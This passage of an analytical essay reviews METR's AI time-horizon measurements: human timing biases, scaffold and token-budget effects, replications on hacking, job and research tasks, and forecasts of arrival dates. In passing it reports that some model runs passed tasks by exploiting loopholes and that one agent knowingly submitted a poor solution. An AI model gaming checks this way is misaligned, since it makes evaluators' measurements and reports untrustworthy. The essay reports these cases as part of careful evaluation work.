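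The best people may have ended up with the hardest tasks without METR intending it, because people had some choice over which tasks to attempt and confident experts may have been more willing to take on hard ones. Dropping failed attempts has a similar effect, even if METR assigns people to tasks at random. Nearly everyone finishes an easy task, so its average time includes slow workers, while the average for a hard task may include only the best of those who tried. Counting failures can correct for the dropped attempts but not for people's choice of tasks, because slower people who never attempted a hard task have no recorded failure on it.

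The effect on the long-run trend would be small. If the people who timed the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the shortest, the full range of task lengths would contain 14 doublings instead of 13, and a doubling time of 207 days would fall to about 192. But if the same twofold difference lay entirely between one-hour and 12-hour tasks, the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 would fall from 97 days to about 76.

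The second case is less likely than it might seem, because most tasks above eight hours have no timings. Their recorded lengths are expert estimates, and the expert may have imagined someone faster or slower than the people METR hired. The likely error in these estimates is the overestimation that Barry describes, which pushes the trend in the opposite direction. If a twofold difference in speed and his central correction both applied, the doubling time between the two models would be about 88 days, close to the 97 days that METR's figures give. Neither error is known well enough to say that they cancel.

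Testing whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks would require knowing which attempts came from the same person. If some people had worked on both short and long tasks, a statistician could estimate each person's speed from the tasks they shared with others and adjust all the times to a common standard. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed for this test.

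## Experiments that change the scaffold and the compute budget

Reanalyses of the success curve and the human completion times take each AI model's passes and failures as given. But a model can fail a task it is able to do because its scaffold suits it badly or because it runs out of tokens, the small units of text that it reads and writes. Evaluators call avoiding such failures elicitation. Like errors in the human times, poor elicitation changes the doubling time only if it affects some horizons more than others, for example because elicitation has improved over the years.

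### How METR sets up a model

According to METR's measurements page, its staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. The model then attempts a separate, larger set of tasks, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Afterwards, METR checks whether the token limit was high enough and looks for runs that passed by exploiting a loophole.

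Most of METR's horizons come from two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and takes the next one. In Triframe, each step starts with an advisor working out a strategy. Several subagents then propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the top-rated one is carried out. The main commercial alternatives are OpenAI's Codex, a simple loop with a more sophisticated file editor, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can also start subagents to search code or plan. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do.

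According to *METR Time Horizons*, most models in the original study ran in Modular, a scaffold that closely resembles ReAct, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. METR had also put weeks of extra work into o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that work made both models' horizons 1.5 times too long compared with the others, correcting them would lengthen the long-run doubling time of 207 days by less than four days, because neither model has much leverage in the trend fit.

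### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI tune Claude Code and Codex to their own models, so many readers suspect that METR's horizons are too short. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this on TH1.1 by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. METR's published TH1.1 horizons are 320 minutes (170–729) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 214 minutes (117–480) for GPT-5.

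Neither commercial scaffold did significantly better or worse than the scaffold it was compared with. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, almost exactly half. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which puts Codex behind by about one standard error. The test is too noisy to show that the scaffolds are equally good, but a large advantage for the commercial ones should have shown up.

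The transcripts suggest why it didn't. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times Opus could query a function, it used up most of the queries with a script that didn't print the results. METR's tasks involve no human input, whereas programmers mostly use these tools interactively and check the work along the way. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much Claude Code helps a programmer.

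This test also has some technical limits. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex might do better with that tool, though the researcher doubts that it would more than double the horizon. METR's adaptations of both tools were still rough, and the scoring at first rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. In earlier, less detailed tests, METR saw no major improvement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4 in Claude Code, or for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex. All five models came out between February and November 2025, so these tests can't show whether better scaffolds have steepened the trend over a longer period.

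### The move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR's change of evaluation software in January 2026 allows a comparison that reaches back to 2024. METR replaced Vivaria, a platform it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The task suite changed at the same time, but METR also ran some models on identical tasks under both systems. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals:

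| Model | Tasks | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TH1 | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | TH1 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | TH1 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 289 (104–1285) | 270 (106–1258) | −7% |
| GPT-4o | TH1.1 | 6 (3–12) | 5 (3–10) | −17% |
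| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 56 (32–90) | 57 (30–101) | +2% |
| o3 | TH1.1 | 116 (72–192) | 119 (73–201) | +3% |

Every pair of intervals overlaps, but that is a weak test for a difference, because the intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks and both systems ran the same tasks. METR compared each model's TH1 scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. If the move had made no difference and the five tests were independent, two or more would pass the 5% threshold only about 2% of the time. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On TH1.1, however, o3's horizon was no shorter in Inspect.

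The effect on the trend depends on which models are at the ends of the line. A line fitted to all five models on the TH1 tasks gives a doubling time of 122 days with the Vivaria horizons and 105 days with the Inspect horizons. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, the earliest of the five. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, switching from Vivaria to Inspect instead lengthens the doubling time, from 115 days to 124.

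TH1.1 still mixes results from Vivaria and Inspect. METR ran the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks in Vivaria, before OpenAI retired the models. Switching to Inspect shortened GPT-4o's horizon by 35% on the old tasks. If it would have shortened the first GPT-4's horizon by as much on the new ones, the doubling time from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would be 138 days instead of 151.

### Larger token budgets

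On software tasks, METR's token limits seem to have been high enough for 2025 models. In the scaffold test, Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by the limit, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the budget above the usual level also added little on two other software benchmarks. The study tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 in a single ReAct-style scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points to the average score. On TerminalBench, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points, but all six models' scores were still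 rising at 10 million, so larger budgets might add more. On METR's TH1, Opus 4.5 scored about nine points higher than o3 and had a horizon three times as long. By that rough conversion, 1.3 points would lengthen a horizon by about a sixth.

The rules for submitting answers mattered more than the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted a run as a success if any submission was right. Even when models weren't told whether an answer was correct, later submissions added 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 8.4 on TerminalBench. Changing this rule partway through a series of measurements could create a jump in the trend.

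Token budgets have a much larger effect on hacking tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% horizon on AISI's cybersecurity suite rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models' horizons grew by a larger factor than older ones', so the trend line through the past year's frontier models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A slope increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. In earlier tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, newer models also kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little.

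A likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that tasks that take people ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes progress look slower than it is.

The figure of 60% is much less certain than the direction of the effect. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, an 80% horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the longest task. AISI also calculated the horizons at small budgets by counting any success after the limit as a failure.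 An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more carefully, so the comparison may exaggerate what a larger budget adds.

AISI's rule suggests that METR's token limits could become too tight as horizons grow. An agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and would use four to eight times as many on an eight-hour task. The rerun with 32 million tokens suggests that the limits were high enough for Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours, but it doesn't show whether they are high enough for models with horizons of 12 hours or more.

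### How uneven elicitation changes the doubling time

If scaffolds improve over time, the trend line combines progress in models with progress in scaffolds. Suppose that better elicitation makes the newest model's horizon too long by a factor of f relative to the oldest model's, and that the advantage grows evenly over a period of length W. Then log₂ f of the measured doublings come from elicitation, and

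1/(true doubling time) = 1/(measured doubling time) − (log₂ f)/W

With f = 1.5, elicitation accounts for 0.585 doublings. The table shows the effect over two years. The last column assumes that only the newest of eleven evenly spaced models had the advantage, which changes the slope of a least-squares line less than a steady drift does.

| Measured doubling time | Corrected, advantage grows evenly | Corrected, newest model only |
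|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 248 days | 224 days |
| 131 days | 146 days | 138 days |
| 89 days | 96 days | 92 days |

Slow trends change most because they contain fewer doublings. If the same steady drift affected the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated on TH2, the true doubling time would be 3.9 months. A tight token limit could cause the opposite error. If it made the newest model's horizon too short by a factor of 1.5, a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be about 119.

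Better elicitation is unlikely to explain most of the recent speed-up. It would have to inflate the newest model's horizon about fourfold relative to the oldest model's to make a true doubling time of 207 days appear as 131 days over two years. The largest change in METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect was about a third.

However, the comparisons that would test this directly are missing. METR has not published a trend for TH1 or TH1.1 in which every model uses the same scaffold and token limit. It also hasn't published horizons for the 2023 GPT-4 models in Claude Code or Codex, or doubling times at several token budgets like those AISI has published for hacking tasks. Some of these experiments may no longer be possible because OpenAI has retired the first GPT-4 and o1-preview.

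### Whether the trend should include better scaffolds

Some critics would count better scaffolds as real progress rather than as a source of error. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in what AI can do in practice came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR should track models in these tools as well as in a common scaffold. The argument is good if the aim is to predict what AI will be able to do, because people use a model together with its scaffold. Measuring how fast the models themselves are improving requires a common scaffold.

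But the post wrongly claims that METR runs every model in a proprietary scaffold called Inspect and never uses Claude Code or Codex. Inspect is open source, and a commenter who evidently works at METR said under *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR had tested both tools. METR also doesn't use the same scaffold for every model on its chart. It used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, and each model seems to do better in the one METR used. For work without human help, the chart may therefore already be close to what the critics want, at least for 2025.

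Researchers also disagree about token budgets. AISI keeps its main series at 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates the newest models most. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets over a wide range. Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they don't produce a single correct doubling time, because the doubling time depends on the budget when newer models make better use of extra tokens. If tokens also get cheaper each year, the same money buys more of them, so horizons measured at a fixed cost will grow faster than horizons measured at a fixed number of tokens.

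## Replications on other benchmarks

If horizons have grown because AI models have improved in general, other researchers should find similar growth on other tasks. A study can differ from METR's in four ways, and each rules out a different explanation for the trend:

- **New tasks** show whether the growth is confined to the kinds of problem in METR's suites.
- **New human timings** show whether errors in METR's timings have tilted the trend line.
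- **A new team** brings its own scaffold, its own scoring and its own choice of which results to include.
- **New AI models**, which METR has not measured, show whether the growth extends beyond the dozen or so systems on its chart.

The number to compare is the doubling time, which does not depend on whether a study timed uniformly fast or uniformly slow people.

### METR's own checks on other tasks

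METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using new tasks and new timings but the same team and most of the same AI models. From published scores on the benchmark's 500 code fixes, Kwa and colleagues calculated that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

Much of the difference probably comes from the annotators' time estimates, which were far too short for the easiest fixes. METR timed workers on six fixes, which fall into two groups. Between the groups, the annotators' estimates differ by a factor of 30 and the workers' times by a factor of four. The annotators' range is therefore about 2.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale (log 30/log 4), which would make the trend 2.5 times too steep. Correcting for that would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170. Correcting by a factor of 2.0 would be enough to match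 the 143 days on METR's tasks. Six fixes are too few to show which correction is right, but enough to discount SWE-bench Verified as evidence that horizons doubled in under three months.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks, some with measured human times and others with rough estimates. On programming contests, mathematics and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about an hour or more, with doubling times of two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were up to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

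METR describes the results across benchmarks as similar exponential trends at different levels, and expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The self-driving result is a reason not to apply one doubling time to all these tasks.

The method did not suit video questions. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video, but a question about it may be no harder than one about a two-minute clip. Human time therefore predicted the models' success poorly, and because success rates changed so little with human time, a doubling time calculated from them means very little.

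### Hacking tasks

Most independent work has been on cybersecurity. In mid-2025, Sean Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks, using AI models from the previous five years and tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The models' horizons doubled about every five months, and the best model had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert six minutes.

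Six minutes is surprisingly short, since o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on METR's tasks that spring. The human times probably explain much of the difference. Peters relied heavily on times from Cybench, a set of contest problems that lists how long the first team took to solve each one. The fastest team in a contest needs far less time than a typical professional, which makes both the tasks and the horizons look shorter. Peters agreed with a commenter that this could be a significant reason for the low figures. Using the fastest team's times would leave the doubling time unchanged only if those teams were faster by the same factor on easy and hard problems.

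The evaluations were also single-shot, which *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists among the study's clear limitations. Peters and Jack Payne set out to extend the study.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a larger study in spring 2026. The study involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An online summary, *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x*, lists seven existing benchmarks and a new dataset of 291 tasks that professionals had calibrated. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of 3.2 hours, according to a passage that Jack Clark quotes in *Import AI 452* (2026).

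Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, and the two results are less than a year apart. Neither study found growth nearly that fast, so their horizons cannot be on the same scale. Their doubling times also differ. Peters found five months over about five years, while Lyptus found nearly ten months over a period that starts only a little earlier. The estimates are similar only when Peters's figure is compared with Lyptus's for 2024 onwards, which leaves out the older models.

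Lyptus's results have the same pattern as METR's, with faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period, but growth was slower in both periods. Lyptus's doubling times are about 298 days over the whole period and 173 days since 2024, compared with 196 and 89 on TH1.1. The token budget may explain part of the gap. Lyptus gave each model two million tokens, and on hacking tasks, low limits hold back newer models the most.

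AISI measures both 50% and 80% horizons on its own tasks. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months for both. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than that trend predicted, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

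The estimated doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 in a single quarter, which suggests that the fit rests on little data. Over 15 months, the two rates give 1.9 and 3.2 doublings, so the trend lines end up differing by a factor of about 2.5. One or two strong models can move a short trend that far. AISI describes its suite as narrow and calls the exponential an imperfect model.

AISI and Lyptus still provide the best independent evidence of fast recent growth. Both used new tasks and new timings and had no part in METR's measurements, and their latest estimates are within about a month of each other. But METR had also tested most of the AI models they used. It added horizons for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex to its chart in February 2026.

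### Labour-market tasks

The study least like METR's found one of the shortest doubling times and is also the clearest case of the method failing. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. The tasks cover management, law, health care, office work and many other fields. A task qualified only if a model was likely to save at least 10% of the worker's time.

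The researchers wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, 12,078 in all, and had five of the 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 and said how long the task would take a person. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Models reached that level 60% of the time and exceeded an average worker's quality 27% of the time.

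Success depended only weakly on task length. A tenfold increase in length lowered the odds of success by only 24%, which is a drop of 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data in a comparable way, the same increase lowered the odds by 66%. In about half of the 22 job families, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Even for computer and mathematical jobs, it was far weaker than in METR's data.

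They fitted the trend with the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + δR + β log₁₀ T

where p is the probability of success, R is the model's release date and T is the human time. A task twice as long lowers the right-hand side by 0.30 × |β|. To keep p the same, a newer model has to make up that amount through δR, so

doubling time = 0.30 × |β|/δ

The doubling time therefore depends on the steepness β. Mertens and colleagues found β = −0.27 and a doubling time of 2.7 months for frontier models released between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, which implies a δ of about 0.03 per month. With the same δ and the steepness they found in METR's data, −1.08, the doubling time would be nearly 11 months.

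Measured by the odds of success on a task of fixed length, progress on the labour-market tasks was much slower than on METR's tasks. A δ of 0.03 per month multiplies those odds by about 1.4 a year. On TH1, a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 and a steepness of 0.86 imply that the odds grew about sevenfold a year. Horizons on the labour-market tasks doubled faster only because each doubling required a much smaller improvement in the odds.

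The flat curve also makes a horizon hard to interpret. METR's 50% horizons are about five times its 80% horizons, whereas with β = −0.27 the ratio would be over 100,000. In the study's figures, frontier models reached 60% success on tasks of about an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, but more than a year later their 80% horizon had still never exceeded about five minutes.

The same problem appears under stricter standards of quality. For answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time was 1.6 months, but the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for answers that were just good enough. Progress on the hardest standard therefore seems fastest when measured by doubling time and slowest when measured by failure rate. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates, which rose by about eight to ten percentage points a year.

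They tested several reasons why their curve might be artificially flat. METR's suite has very easy tasks lasting a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changed its β only from −1.08 to −0.99. Fitting each model separately made little difference. Bad estimates of task length flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap.

Unreliable ratings also flatten the slope. If raters give the wrong verdict a fraction e of the time, the measured slope near 50% success is about 1 − 2e times the true slope. The error rate would have to be about 37%, not much better than guessing, to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. Both kinds of noise together could explain more of the gap than either alone, but probably not all of it.

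The form of the tasks is a more likely cause. Each prompt gave the model all the information it needed and limited the answer to 700 words. Much of a two-day task at work is finding information, trying things and talking to people. Once somebody has put the results into a prompt, the rest may be no harder than a two-hour task. METR's agents have to do the intermediate steps themselves, and can fail at any of them.

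The study shows that the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty for a broad class of office work, at least when the model only has to write the final answer. A forecast based on doubling times therefore has little meaning for that kind of work. The study neither confirms nor refutes METR's growth rate.

### An index that uses no human timings

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of timing people. The research group Epoch AI builds it from many benchmarks with a form of item response theory. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak from strong models, the expected score is

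σ(a(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve. Models that took several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so a weak model from 2023 and a strong one from 2026 can appear on one scale even if they never took the same test. Nguyen and Fithian point out the cost, which is that the index has no external unit. Doubling every C and D and halving every a would give exactly the same predictions. A gain of ten points therefore has no meaning in hours, and the index cannot provide a doubling time of its own.

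The index can help show whether progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures, including the index, and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. In METR's data, steady progress may have looked like a speed-up because task difficulty stays flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes long. The index does not measure progress by task length, so this flat stretch cannot distort it.

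*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the objection that benchmark scores may only rank models, showing that one is better than another but not by how much. A claim about acceleration needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. The logistic formula supplies such a scale, but a different formula would stretch some parts of it and squeeze others, which could enlarge or remove a bend in the trend. The objection is weaker when several measures with different scales bend at about the same date, as Epoch found.

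The measures all cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI notes that these fields are natural targets for reinforcement learning and that other work may not have sped up as much. The index is good evidence that progress on checkable tasks has been faster since 2024, but it doesn't show whether horizons double every three months or every five.

### OpenAI's records of delegated research

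Researchers at AI companies now hand much of their work to coding agents, which makes it possible to measure success on tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two ranges of estimated human effort. The last two rows of this table come from drawing METR's logistic curve through those rates, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint:

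| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 min | 16 min |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete at that level of success therefore more than doubled in seven months, regardless of which curve is fitted. The fitted 50% horizon doubled about every five months, similar to the estimates for hacking. All four horizons are rough estimates because they lie below or just above two hours, the lower end of the two ranges.

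The levels are far below what METR's trend would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that they contradict the trend. He compared 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations that convert scores on Epoch's index to METR horizons. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure was therefore about 12 minutes. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

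Naam is right that a horizon on METR's tasks greatly overstates what an agent can do unaided in a company's daily work. METR has found a smaller gap of the same kind, with agents doing substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. But the 33-fold gap is limited evidence against METR's measurements, because METR's hours and OpenAI's may be for people who know the code to different degrees. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, adjusting for this difference would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to between two and seven.

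An 80% success rate may also be impossible for any agent to reach. METR checks that its tasks are possible, but people at work delegate some tasks that cannot be done as described. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 80% of them, however short the tasks were. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms he has received. Such tasks would affect an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one.

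His claim about slow growth depends on the same choice. In the table, the 80% horizon grew by about a quarter in seven months, a doubling time of around 19 months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Success improved a great deal on long tasks, and the fitted curve became flatter. On METR's suites the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so this is a real discrepancy if it holds up. It could mean that agents in daily use keep failing for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context, or it could be an artefact of extrapolating to 80% from ranges where no success rate exceeded 46%.

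OpenAI warns that the rise may not be purely a gain in capability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, success rates rise even if the agents haven't improved. But the figures understate the improvement if researchers respond to better agents by assigning harder tasks. For example, suppose that by October half of the two-to-four-hour tasks were of a new, harder kind with a 20% success rate. For the average to be 46%, agents would have to succeed on 72% of the old kind, so the true gain on comparable tasks would be from 23% to 72%.

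The mix of tasks matters because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI put the success rate from August to mid-October at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Moving a fifth of all tasks from the second kind to the first would raise the average by about 11 percentage points, nearly half of the increase from 23% to 46%.

The definition of success is also strict. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If success requires no intervention, an agent that does seven hours of work and asks one question has failed, though it may have saved most of a day.

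OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by giving old and new agents the same sample of past tasks. Until then, the figures are good evidence that horizons in real research are much shorter than in METR's suites, and weaker evidence that they are growing at a comparable rate.

### What agreement means when the AI models are the same

The studies differ widely in how much they changed:

| Study | Tasks | Source of human times | AI models | Doubling time (95% interval) | What was new |
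|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, METR's tasks, for comparison | 170 | Mostly measured | 12, 2019–2025 | 207 days (166–240) | – |
| Kwa and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Annotators' estimates | Frontier models, late 2023–2024 | About 70 days | Tasks, timings |
| METR, across domains | Nine benchmarks | Measured and estimated | Models up to mid-2025 | 2–6 months for software and reasoning | Tasks, timings |
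| Peters, hacking | Five benchmarks | Estimates | Leading models over five years | About 5 months | Tasks, timings, team |
| Lyptus, hacking, via The Decoder | Seven benchmarks and a 291-task dataset | Ten professionals took part | GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 | 9.8 months; 5.7 since 2024 | Tasks, timings, team |
| AISI, hacking | At least 78 | Times for human experts | Frontier models since late 2024 | 4.7 months (80% horizon) | Tasks, timings, team |
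| Mertens and colleagues, jobs | 6,648 | Workers' estimates | 41; frontier models for the trend | 2.7 months, on a nearly flat curve | Tasks, timings, team, some models |
| OpenAI, delegated research | Researchers' own tasks | Estimates | OpenAI's agents, March–October 2026 | About 5 months (50% horizon, from two ranges) | Tasks, timings, team, some models |

The best replications are in hacking, and they make three of the four changes. The two studies that also include some new models have different weaknesses, because task length barely matters in one and the tasks keep changing in the other.

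Apart from the labour-market study, the recent doubling times range from 70 days to nearly six months, and the shortest has a known timing error. These estimates agree only loosely and do not favour a doubling time of four months over one of six. They do rule out the idea that METR's tasks alone produced the exponential growth, and they make a doubling time of a year or more since 2024 unlikely for work that a program can check.

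Even close agreement would add less than the number of studies suggests, because the results are not independent. Suppose a model's measured horizon differs from the underlying trend for two reasons. One part of the difference belongs to the model and appears in every study, for example because its developer had found an unusually good training method. The other part belongs to the particular tasks and timings. If the two parts have standard deviations u and e, the uncertainty in a trend averaged over K studies of the same models is proportional to

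√(u² + e²/K)

More studies shrink only the second term. If u and e are equal, going from one study to six reduces the uncertainty by 24%, and an unlimited number of studies would reduce it by 29%. The rest remains because there are few frontier models, and most come from three or four companies that use similar methods.

Testing o3 and GPT-4 on six benchmarks is a good way to measure how much better o3 was, and the part of the result that the benchmarks share is not an error for that purpose. But for estimating how fast AI developers can be expected to improve their models, o3 is one draw from a small sample, no matter how many benchmarks it is tested on.

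The published studies may also agree more than a random selection of benchmarks would. Researchers can calculate a sensible doubling time only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether models succeed, so tasks like the video questions tend to drop out of the comparison. That selection favours software, hacking and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks.

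The set of frontier models from 2024 is fixed, so new evidence on the growth rate has to come from later releases. After AISI made its February estimate, the next two leading models it measured were well above the estimated trend line.

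## From the fitted trend to arrival dates

A fitted trend gives an arrival date through one formula. If the horizon is H₀ at date t₀ and doubles every D months, it reaches a target H* at

t* = t₀ + D · log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. Take a starting horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, about the longest that TH1.1 can measure reliably, and a target of 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work. The target is 10.4 times the start, or 3.4 doublings away. The date then depends on the doubling time:

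| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | Short end of the TH2 interval | 7 months | November 2026 |
| 3.6 months | TH2 estimate | 12 months | April 2027 |
| 4.9 months | Long end of the TH2 interval | 17 months | August 2027 |
| 7 months | Trend since 2019 | 24 months | March 2028 |

The earliest of these dates has arrived. According to Faisal, the best horizons METR reported that month were about a working week. A doubling time of 2.1 months from that start therefore looks too short, although the 16 hours and the working week come from different task suites.

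A twofold error in the starting horizon adds or removes one doubling, so it moves the arrival date by one doubling time. If the true horizon in April 2026 was eight hours, the second date in the table becomes August 2027 and the last becomes October 2028. The largest systematic timing error that ErnestScribbler considered was a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about four months on the TH2 trend and eight months on the long-run trend.

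The starting horizon also depends on whether the forecaster uses the newest model or the fitted line. In the original data, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, but the line fitted to all twelve models gave about 54 minutes for the same date. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon reaches 167 hours in December 2028 if the forecast starts from o3, and in July 2029 if it starts from the line.

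### Why date intervals are lopsided and widen with distance

The time needed is the number of doublings divided by the trend slope, so a symmetric error in the slope gives an asymmetric error in the arrival date. The seven frontier models of 2024 and 2025 in the original data had a trend slope of 3.4 doublings a year, with a standard error of about 0.7. Two standard errors in each direction give slopes of 2.0 and 4.8. Reaching 167 hours from o3's horizon requires 6.5 doublings, which would take 1.9 years at the central slope, 1.4 years at the steeper one and 3.3 years at the shallower one. The central date is March 2027, and the interval runs from August 2026, seven months earlier, to July 2028, 16 months later.

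METR's published intervals are less lopsided than this and are skewed slightly in the opposite direction. The TH2 interval extends 1.5 months below its central estimate and 1.3 months above it. This is probably because the uncertainty in the strongest models' horizons extends much further above the estimates than below them, so some bootstrap samples produce very steep trend lines.

Intervals also widen with distance because an error in the slope adds up over the years. At date x, the standard error of a fitted line is

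s · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the scatter of the models around the line and the expression under the root is the leverage formula applied to date x. For the twelve models of the original study, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings, this is 0.24 doublings in April 2025, 0.57 in mid-2029 and 1.06 at the start of 2035. Dividing by the slope converts these to errors in the date of about two, four and seven months. All of them assume that the trend stays straight.

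### METR's simulation of a one-month horizon

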